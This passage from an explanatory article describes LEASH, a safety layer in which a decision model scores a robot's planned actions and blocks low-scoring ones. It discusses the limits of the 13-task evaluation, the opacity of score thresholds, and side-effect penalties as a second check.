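1. Before planning starts, the decision model scores the instruction itself. Moving a cup to a coaster gets 0.9, so the task goes ahead.
2. The planning model proposes the shortest route, which passes over the laptop. This gets 0.2, so the software blocks it before the arm moves.
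3. The planning model looks at the scene again and proposes a route around the laptop. This gets 0.8, and the arm carries it out.
4. Before the gripper opens, the decision model checks whether releasing the cup there is safe. If the score is above 0.5, the robot lets go.

The researchers used a decision model partly for speed, because it only has to give a score or pick an answer. A general-purpose model they tried first took about 20 seconds per check, and a single task needed ten or more checks.

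LEASH reduced the harm rate of all six planning models while largely preserving their ability to finish tasks. Four of them caused no harm in 13 tasks on the physical robot, which is encouraging, but 13 tasks are too few to establish that a robot is safe. If each task had one run, a robot with a true harm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of causing no harm in any of the 13. Zhu and colleagues also designed both the benchmark and the safety policy, so the policy may work better on these tasks than in an unfamiliar kitchen.

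An inspector can check a safety standard's distance limit of 0.89 m with a tape measure, but the threshold in LEASH is a safety score, and a score of 0.6 doesn't correspond to anything outside the model. To find out whether the threshold is high enough, people have to run many tasks and count the failures. They have to repeat this whenever someone replaces the decision model, because the new model may give the same action a different score.

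None of the combined systems described here calculates empowerment or penalises side effects, although either could be a useful second check. In the laptop task, a side-effect penalty would discourage the direct route if the robot's forward model predicted a spill, because soaking the laptop would make many later states unreachable. The penalty would apply even if the language model failed to identify the laptop as important. It would also protect a broken laptop that the resident was about to throw away, whereas a language model might correctly treat it as rubbish if she had left it beside the bin.

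These studies don't test the approaches against one another, so they don't show which works best. Sermanet and colleagues compared constitutions, and Zhu and colleagues compared the same models with and without their safety layer. A fairer comparison would test a language model, a side-effect penalty and an empowerment calculation on the same robot and tasks. The tasks would need to include both blocked hallways and other people's cups, since a test with only one of these would favour the method designed for it.
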